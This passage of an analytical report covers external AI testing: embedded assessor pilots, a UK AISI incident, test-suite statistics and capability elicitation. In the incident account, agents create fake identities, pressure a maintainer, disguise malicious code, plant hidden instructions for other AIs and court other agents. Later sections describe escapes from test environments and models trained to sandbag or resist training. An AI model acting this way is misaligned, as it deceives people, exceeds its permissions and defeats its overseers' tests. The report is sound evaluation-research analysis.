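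OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for the pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot was much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors.

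Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce also said it would report which of its requests OpenAI refused.

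Apollo Research negotiated similar rights to explain its limitations. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

These projects build on shorter exercises earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR staff also tested how well Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their own agents, working with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, on the OpenAI test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest commitment of staff.

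| Exercise | Subject | Staff and time |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | Risks from agents used inside the companies | Four weeks |
| METR at Anthropic, published March 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents | One person, three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published October 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents | Two people, three weeks |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
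| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whether models try to subvert alignment or controls | Six people, four months |

The five concern how models behave inside the company and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved, and none is mainly a dangerous-capability evaluation. But they show that developers can give outsiders far more than the ability to query a finished model, which weakens the claim that confidentiality makes deeper capability testing impossible.

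### The UK incident of July 2026

UK AISI wants to know what a capable attacker could do with a model, so it has often given models the tools an attacker would have. In July 2026 it ran an exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, reports 122 runs by seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems. The testers gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

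On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

A review of all 122 runs found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

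In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code, and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

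The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being careful. The agents used an internet connection that the testers had left open, and did not break out of their virtual machines.

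Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions. UK AISI had not told the agents to stay off other people's systems or to avoid deceiving anyone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. General security software raised the alarm, but monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. UK AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

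The institute had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access, and acknowledged that it had been too slow to revisit that decision. It had some warning. In April it reported that an agent in one of its test environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. On July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

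### Recovery and its price

UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By October 1, about nine weeks after the alert, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It could then resume most of its evaluation work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the meantime, it had published a study of GPT-6 Astra in simulations, which found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

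This is good evidence that a competent institute can keep testing. UK AISI found the problem through its own security team, stopped the tests within an hour, told the public and fixed much of what had gone wrong in about two months. The incident also revealed behaviour the institute had not anticipated, and finding such behaviour is part of the purpose of testing.

But nine weeks is a long time for a testing system with deadlines, more than twice the 30 days in the American order. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on a single day during the pause. If a law had required UK AISI's highest-risk tests before release, officials would have had to delay those models or waive the tests. A small nonprofit might have taken longer, since UK AISI could assign several teams to the repairs and had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

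The incident also makes the 2024 suites a weaker guide to what testing requires now. An agent with o1's hacking ability could do only limited damage with an open internet connection. With stronger models, testers have to choose between realism and safety. Cutting off the internet removes the danger to outsiders, but it makes the test less like a real attack and may understate what an attacker could achieve. UK AISI is trying to keep some of both by tightly controlling connections and watching the agents continuously, which is slower and more expensive than marking answers or checking whether a model found a flag.

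Other testers have had similar trouble. Khanna cites security researchers who reported that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. One of OpenAI's incidents involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. If so, developers need secure test environments well before most proposed rules would require a test.

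By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are wrong, developers will be accountable to the same regulator both for running the adversarial tests the Act requires and for any damage their models do during those tests.

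## What a small number of tasks can and cannot show

Test suites tend to be small, like the sets of 40 and 47 hacking challenges used to test o1. Simple statistics can put limits on what we can infer from a few results about all similar tasks, but only under assumptions that real suites rarely meet.

### When a model fails every task

The inability argument looks strongest when a model fails everything. Suppose that the model would solve a share p of all tasks of some kind, and that testers draw n of those tasks at random. The model fails any one of them with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, it fails all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the true success rate:

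p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n tasks in a suite, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is close to 3/n, unless n is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the model would fail all n tasks less than one time in 20.

| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
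| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A model that fails all ten tasks in a suite might still be able to solve a quarter of similar tasks. This upper bound is often looser for the tasks that matter most, because suites contain fewer of them. Cybench has 16 challenges that took the first human team more than 75 minutes, and o1 failed them all. That gives an upper bound of 17% on its success rate, which is too low because the 75-minute cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. UK AISI's suite had only two expert-level challenges, so a model that failed both could have a true success rate as high as 78%.

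The error bars that researchers usually report are unreliable for small test suites. For a score s on n pass-or-fail tasks, the usual standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero when s is zero, so a model that fails every task appears to have a perfectly certain score. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual method on simulated results with known true scores. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, which both work for small samples and are just as easy to calculate.

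Running the same tasks more often doesn't make up for having too few of them. Ten attempts at each of 40 challenges give 400 results but still cover only 40 challenges. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates uncertainty about which questions the testers happened to pick from randomness in the model's answers. Repetition reduces only the randomness in the answers. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, it can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

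Repeating a task helps catch behaviour that appears only in some runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examined agents that sometimes do irreversible damage while working on ordinary tasks. The most capable model did such damage on only one of 20 tasks. A single run of that task would miss the damage 84% of the time, but ten independent runs would all miss it only about 17% of the time.

### The uncertain gap between o1 and older models

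o1's lead on Cybench, 18 challenges to 14, is uncertain. US AISI and UK AISI reported standard errors of 8.0 and 7.6 percentage points for the two scores, 45% and 35%. Their charts show one standard error on each side of the score, which is much narrower than a 95% interval. For o1, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 61%.

If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or 11 points. The 95% interval for o1's lead would run from −12 to +32 points, which would not rule out o1 being worse. Separate tests would need roughly 370 challenges per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap.

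But both models attempted the same challenges, so testers can compare their results on each one. Miller recommends this paired analysis because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved. It solved four that the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two models that solved 14, did not, and the two had the same result on the other 36. Pairing the results reduces the standard error of the gap to 4.8 points and narrows the interval to about 1 to 19 points.

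The normal approximation behind this apparent lead is unreliable with only four disagreements. If the two models were equally likely to win each disagreement, all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is suggestive but not enough to establish a lead. One of the four wins was a challenge that o1 solved in just one of its ten attempts. If its true chance per attempt was 10%, ten new attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

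Whether o1 was "better" also depends on which tasks the comparison is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. o1 clearly scored higher on these 40 challenges, but it's uncertain whether it would on 40 new ones.

Small suites are better for ranking models than for measuring how capable each one is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew random subsets of tasks from several agent benchmarks. Fifteen tasks per benchmark were enough to nearly reproduce the full ranking of models, with an average correlation of 0.93, although the paper does not claim that the full ranking was valid. This gives some support to testers who argue, as the two institutes did about o1, that a new model is roughly as capable as those already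 on the market. But failing to find a clear difference does not show that two models are equal, and the paired interval for o1 is compatible with a lead of 19 points.

### How far a clean result should shift a belief

An upper bound doesn't say how much more confident anyone should be that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for harmful outputs, such as dangerous answers to hostile prompts. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the worrying one, the model gives a harmful output to a share p of prompts. Under the acceptable one, the share is rp, where r is between 0 and 1, so r = 0.5 means half as much harm. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that clean result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

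likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the test provided no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable hypothesis. If τ (tau) is the ratio that the tester wants to reach, the number of prompts required is approximately

n ≈ −ln(τ) / (p(1 − r))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the worrying harm rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is half that, and the tester wants to halve the odds, so τ = 0.5. The approximation gives 0.693 / 0.005, or about 139 prompts, and the exact formula gives 138. Someone who started at even odds would then put the chance of the worrying hypothesis at one in three.

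AdvBench, a widely used public set of hostile prompts, contains 520 prompts. If a worrying model has a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on all 520 divides the odds that the tested model is worrying by about 14. If the rate is 0.1%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.77, so someone who started at 50% should still be at 43%. At that rate, a worrying model would produce only about half a harmful output, on average, in 520 prompts, so seeing none is unsurprising. Halving the odds would take 1,386 prompts.

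The right τ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur calls it an overcorrection to conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. A few hundred prompts can provide substantial evidence that a harm is not common, and a developer can calculate in advance what it could claim from a clean result.

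A few trials can also be enough if the test separates the hypotheses sharply. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical rates, in which an expert campaign would succeed against a worrying model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is worrying ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% harm rate, and two cut them 81-fold. If the campaign would instead succeed against acceptable models 85% of the time, one failure cuts the odds by only a third. A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

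This applies to dangerous capabilities by analogy, with the harm rate replaced by the share of tasks that a dangerously skilled model would solve. That share need not be tiny. If a dangerous model would solve half the tasks in a suite and an acceptable model would solve a tenth, four straight failures would cut the odds that the tested model is dangerous more than tenfold. A small suite can therefore be good evidence of inability if a dangerous model would usually solve its tasks.

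It is hard to know whether a model that had the ability would pass the test. Kaur suggests checking with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, which testers put through the same procedure. No such model exists when the ability would be new to models. Testers could use human experts instead, but different things may be hard for people and for models. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

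### Rare successes and many attempts

A success rate that is negligible in a test can matter a lot after release. If a model succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^k. That is about 1% for ten attempts, so the model would almost always fail a Pass@10 test. The chance rises to more than 99.99% over 10,000 attempts.

How much repeated attempts help depends on the task. An attacker can run a hacking agent thousands of times and let software check whether it got in. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out whether one attempt worked, and may not recognise the one good answer among a thousand. Repetition also helps only if each attempt has a real chance of success, and a model that lacks essential knowledge may fail 10,000 times for the same reason.

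Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such rare events from small samples. Instead of recording only whether a prompt produced the harmful output, they measured the probability that it would. If prompt i has probability p_i, the chance of at least one harmful output from n prompts is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Most of this risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities, once transformed, rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the top ten prompts in a small test and extended it to a much larger set.

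The method was tested on requests for how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest single prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close across all the settings tested. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

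This is progress because a developer can get a warning from a test in which nothing goes wrong. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests. The researchers also assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, and did not study attackers who change tactics in response to the model. In most of their experiments, they could read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. Testers cannot do that for a long hacking task with many possible routes to success, so they would have to estimate small probabilities by running the whole task many times.

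### Why real suites are weaker than the formulas imply

All these formulas treat the tasks as independent, but tasks in the same suite often test the same skill. A model that can't use a certain debugging tool will fail every challenge that requires it. Miller found that accounting for such overlap tripled the standard errors on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

A common correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of tasks in a related group and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a group. Cybench draws its 40 challenges from four competitions, an average of ten each. If the correlation within each competition were only 0.1, the 40 challenges would provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. The upper bound after 40 failures would then rise from about 7% to 13%. Kaur warns that substituting this smaller number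 is only a rough guide, but correlation always makes it more likely that the model will fail every task, which makes that result less informative.

The amount of overlap between tasks varies widely across benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared how 16 AI systems performed on the tasks in dozens of benchmarks. About 70% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, provided reasonably independent information, while most tasks in two coding benchmarks appeared to measure the same underlying ability. In UK AISI's hacking suite, almost all of the operating-system challenges also required skills from other categories, so the scores for separate categories were partly based on the same evidence.

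A more serious problem is where the tasks come from. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks. Some relied on whatever data was easy to get, 12.3% entirely and 27.0% in part. To compare results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Few of these benchmarks were dangerous-capability suites, but random sampling is even harder for those suites because there is no list of all possible attacks to sample from.

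US AISI was estimating how the models would do on new challenges drawn from the same distribution as Cybench, so the standard errors for o1 apply to hacking competitions and not to real attacks. The institutes also noted that their error bars didn't cover how the results might change with a different agent design. Adding more competition challenges would narrow the interval without making the tasks any more like an attack. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm after release.

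Published error bars are often too small even for new questions of the same kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40% to 60% too small.

A small suite can also be informative if its tasks are chosen deliberately rather than sampled at random. If an attack requires a certain step and a model can't do an easy version of that step, that failure is more informative than failures on 40 miscellaneous puzzles. Bean and colleagues note that small, well-designed sets can be more valid than large ones. Testers also learn from how a model fails. Specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency read transcripts of o1's attempts, which can show whether a model was one typing error from success or had no workable approach. *Improving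 Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes its 156 tasks for each combination of model and language as too few for firm statistical conclusions, and gives priority to patterns of behaviour over exact scores.

### Testing often enough, and at the right level

Even a good test suite measures only one AI model at one time, while legislators want a warning before a dangerous ability arrives. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples, and assigns the tests a sensitivity at each level. Testers use the highest level they detect as their estimate, so they can underestimate an AI model's danger but never overestimate it. If the AI model has passed a threshold by a distance d and the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance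 that testers have missed the crossing is e^(−kd).

In the first example, danger rises by one level per time step, and the threshold is level 5. One group's tests are four times as sensitive as the other's. On average, the group with the more sensitive tests detects the crossing half a step late, and the other group detects it 1.5 steps late. When danger reaches the top of the scale, there is still a just under 10% chance that the other group has missed the crossing.

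Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, to represent a case where nobody has funded harder tests. The weaker group's chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%, while the better group's is about 10%. These figures can be reproduced by assuming that below level 6 the sensitivity is 0.5 for the weaker group and 2 for the better one. The weaker group's chance is then e^−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. Good tests just above the threshold can therefore make up for poor coverage at higher levels. If the threshold is in the poorly tested region, both groups miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

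Testing frequency matters because the delay is measured in steps of AI progress, not months. If testers see only a few large jumps in ability, their estimate can suddenly fall far behind, perhaps after a model has already passed the threshold. Starting late also makes it harder to catch up, since testers must build the same suite in less time and with less knowledge of the trend. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of ability, which show the trend leading up to a threshold, and tests for more severe dangers, which help testers prepare for a jump.

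Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fit on one scale, tests can raise false alarms, and the researchers could not work out how sensitive existing suites from METR or Apollo Research are. Their percentages are therefore only illustrative. Still, UK AISI's 2024 hacking suite covered expert-level skills so thinly that it would have given poor warning of a model approaching that level.

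## Why a test can understate what a model can do

Confidence limits on a test score don't account for why a model failed. It may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too early. The score is the same in each case, and adding more tasks doesn't fix this. If US AISI had tested o1 on 4,000 hacking challenges instead of 40, with the same limit of 100 messages, it would have measured more precisely what o1 could do in 100 messages, but not what it could do with more.

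In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get those answers, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Testers can prove that a model possesses a capability by finding one prompt that works, but to prove that it doesn't, they would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try.

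Even this standard is too narrow for some releases. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it omits abilities the model would show after a little more training, which matter if users can download the model or train it through the developer's service.

### The parts of elicitation

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than any other way of raising a score, but it is hard to do systematically. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, and a tester could easily overlook a detail like that.

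Better scaffolds and more careful set-ups can make a much larger difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results showing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. Good scaffolds take time to build. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning them for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and outside testers often have only a few weeks for their entire evaluation.

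Tools make up for things that language models do badly, such as exact calculation. US AISI would have understated what a biologist could do with the model if it had tested it without the bioinformatics software that raised o1's scores on DNA sequences.

More attempts help when the user can recognise a success, which is the assumption behind Pass@10. Testers can also let a model submit an answer, revise it and submit again within one attempt. The computing budget limits both attempts and revisions. Testers usually set it as a cap on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and end the attempt when the model reaches the cap.

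Testers need a version of the model without its safeguards so that refusals don't lower the score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that such tests estimate the harm an attacker could do with unrestricted access, and that developers should publish them alongside tests of the protected model. Training meant to delete dangerous knowledge can also mislead testers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which this training often only hid the knowledge, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) brought it back.

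The most thorough way to find abilities that a test missed is to train the model further on similar tasks, but few outside testers can do this. The results are also harder to interpret, because the training can add new abilities as well as reveal existing ones.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for this work. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, and keep test answers out of the material they use for tuning. They work through the prompting techniques that might help, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and fix blatant failures. They also report what didn't work so colleagues don't repeat it. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. A checklist makes it easier to see how hard the testers tried, but they still need to judge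 whether they tried hard enough.

### What happens when testers raise the budget

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, reported how models performed on hacking tasks when given much more computing. Each tested models released up to November 2025 on some of its private tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condensed the earlier record so that the agent could continue.

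The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains became steadily more expensive. Still, an attempt under UK AISI's cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. UK AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that the result might not hold outside hacking.

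A larger study in June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested that on seven benchmarks and 12 models, though only two of the models took all seven. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked on software, mathematics, medical and general expert questions. All six used the same simple scaffold and made ten attempts at each task. In five of the ten, the software reported whether each answer was right. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The researchers also used existing results from two UK AISI hacking tests: a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges and a 32-step cyber range called The Last Ones.

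| Benchmark | Typical published budget, in tokens | Cap in this study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

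The gains on the first two benchmarks varied so much between models that the spread was almost as large as the average. The evaluation also included only 12 FrontierMath problems.

The software gains are small partly because the researchers measured them from the top of the range of published budgets, which is already high for software. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. How much a tester would miss therefore depends on the budget, ranging from a little at the high end of current practice to a lot at the low end.

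On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even their scores at the cap are lower bounds. On the medical questions, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

The best way to divide a budget also varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts solved 61% of the questions at least once, while one long attempt with the same total budget solved 42%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who always divides the budget the same way will underestimate some models.

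McFadyen and colleagues scored generously in one respect, counting an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The generous rule makes more sense for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, than for advice that the user can't check.

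### One model at two budgets

UK AISI measured hacking ability by time horizon, using a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes when it was limited to 2.5 million tokens and about four hours when it was limited to 50 million.

Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above two hours. A tester using the lower cap would report a horizon of a third of that threshold, and a tester using the higher cap would report twice the threshold. Neither would have made a mistake, but if an attempt at the higher cap costs about $10, the second result is a much better guide to what an attacker could do.

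Low token caps cut off the longest tasks first. For 78 of its own hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks, UK AISI compared the time people took with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. A task that took people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. If the cap had been the model's only limit, raising it 20-fold should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold. The horizon grew only sixfold, which suggests the model was also reaching the limits of its ability.

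The cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Over the past year, the trend in estimated horizons was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the lower cap and 40 to 50 days at the higher one. For the most capable models tested, raising the cap lengthened the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14. At the lower cap's growth rate, that increase takes six to eight months, so a tester using the lower cap is roughly that far behind.

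These results cast less doubt on older tests. UK AISI says that until recently, many models got stuck early and a larger budget mostly added cost. The 100-message limit therefore probably lowered o1's score less than it would lower a current model's. But a developer that keeps the same cap from year to year will underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

Neither study tested help with biological weapons. UK AISI found that extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and thinks it may help less where feedback is slow or unreliable. That probably includes laboratory advice.

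UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If it doesn't, that is much better evidence of inability than a single low score, but only for the scaffold and methods that the testers used.

### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

Raising a test's budget can show that an earlier test missed something, but not how much the new test still misses. To measure that, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. They make one by hiding a skill the model has, then check which methods recover it.

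Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as coding, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. For multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, much of the skill often stayed hidden, however many they used.

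The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training favours the correct ones. This needs a way to mark answers but no demonstrations. It often worked, but it struggled when the locked model rarely produced a good answer to learn from, as happened in mathematics. The same problem could arise with a dangerous skill that no human has mastered, because nobody could write the demonstrations.

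Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods of recovering hidden skills in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and further training could both work in that comparison, but only further training worked for writing code. Activation steering, which nudges the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, failed.

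Le and colleagues got a version of steering to work by setting the model's internal activity to the level it has when the model answers honestly, instead of nudging it. Across 11 password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It failed on models trained with "circuit-breaking", which disrupts a model's internal activity whenever it works on a restricted subject.

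A practical weakness of the method is that it needs examples of the model answering honestly. The researchers got these from the password-locked models by using the password. A real tester would need another way to get honest answers, which is most of the problem that elicitation is supposed to solve.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic contest between two teams from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform on particular tests. The other team had limited time to investigate. Prompting did not help with Cedar, which improved less than some of the honest models did. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't work either, although it had in *The Elicitation Game*.

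Training on one correct demonstration from the test itself recovered the full ability of both models. Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges, gained about 35 percentage points on them after training on a hacking demonstration, and almost nothing after training on other tasks. The investigators ran out of time to try the hacking demonstration during the contest, so they discovered its effect only afterwards.

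The method can also raise a score by more than the model was hiding. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so the demonstration apparently did more than undo the concealment. Some honest models also gained about 10 points on other tests. This is a drawback when trying to catch a model that deliberately underperforms. It matters less when estimating the most a user could get out of the model, because a user who can train the model could do the same thing.

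These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is, because researchers trained the models to hide their skills and could undo this with more training. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models trained to resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on unrelated ones. The evidence suggests that testers can usually recover most of a hidden skill if they can train the model and have good demonstrations of the tasks they care about.

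### Gains that arrive after release

Even perfect elicitation before release can only use the methods that exist at the time. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, examine improvements that don't depend on a better underlying model. They attribute these "non-model gains" to extra computing, better systems built around the model, and restricted assets.

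Extra computing can let a weak model catch up with a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a small, freely downloadable Qwen model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by combining many of its own answers in a new way. An attacker could use a technique like this on a downloaded model without having to get past a company's safeguards.

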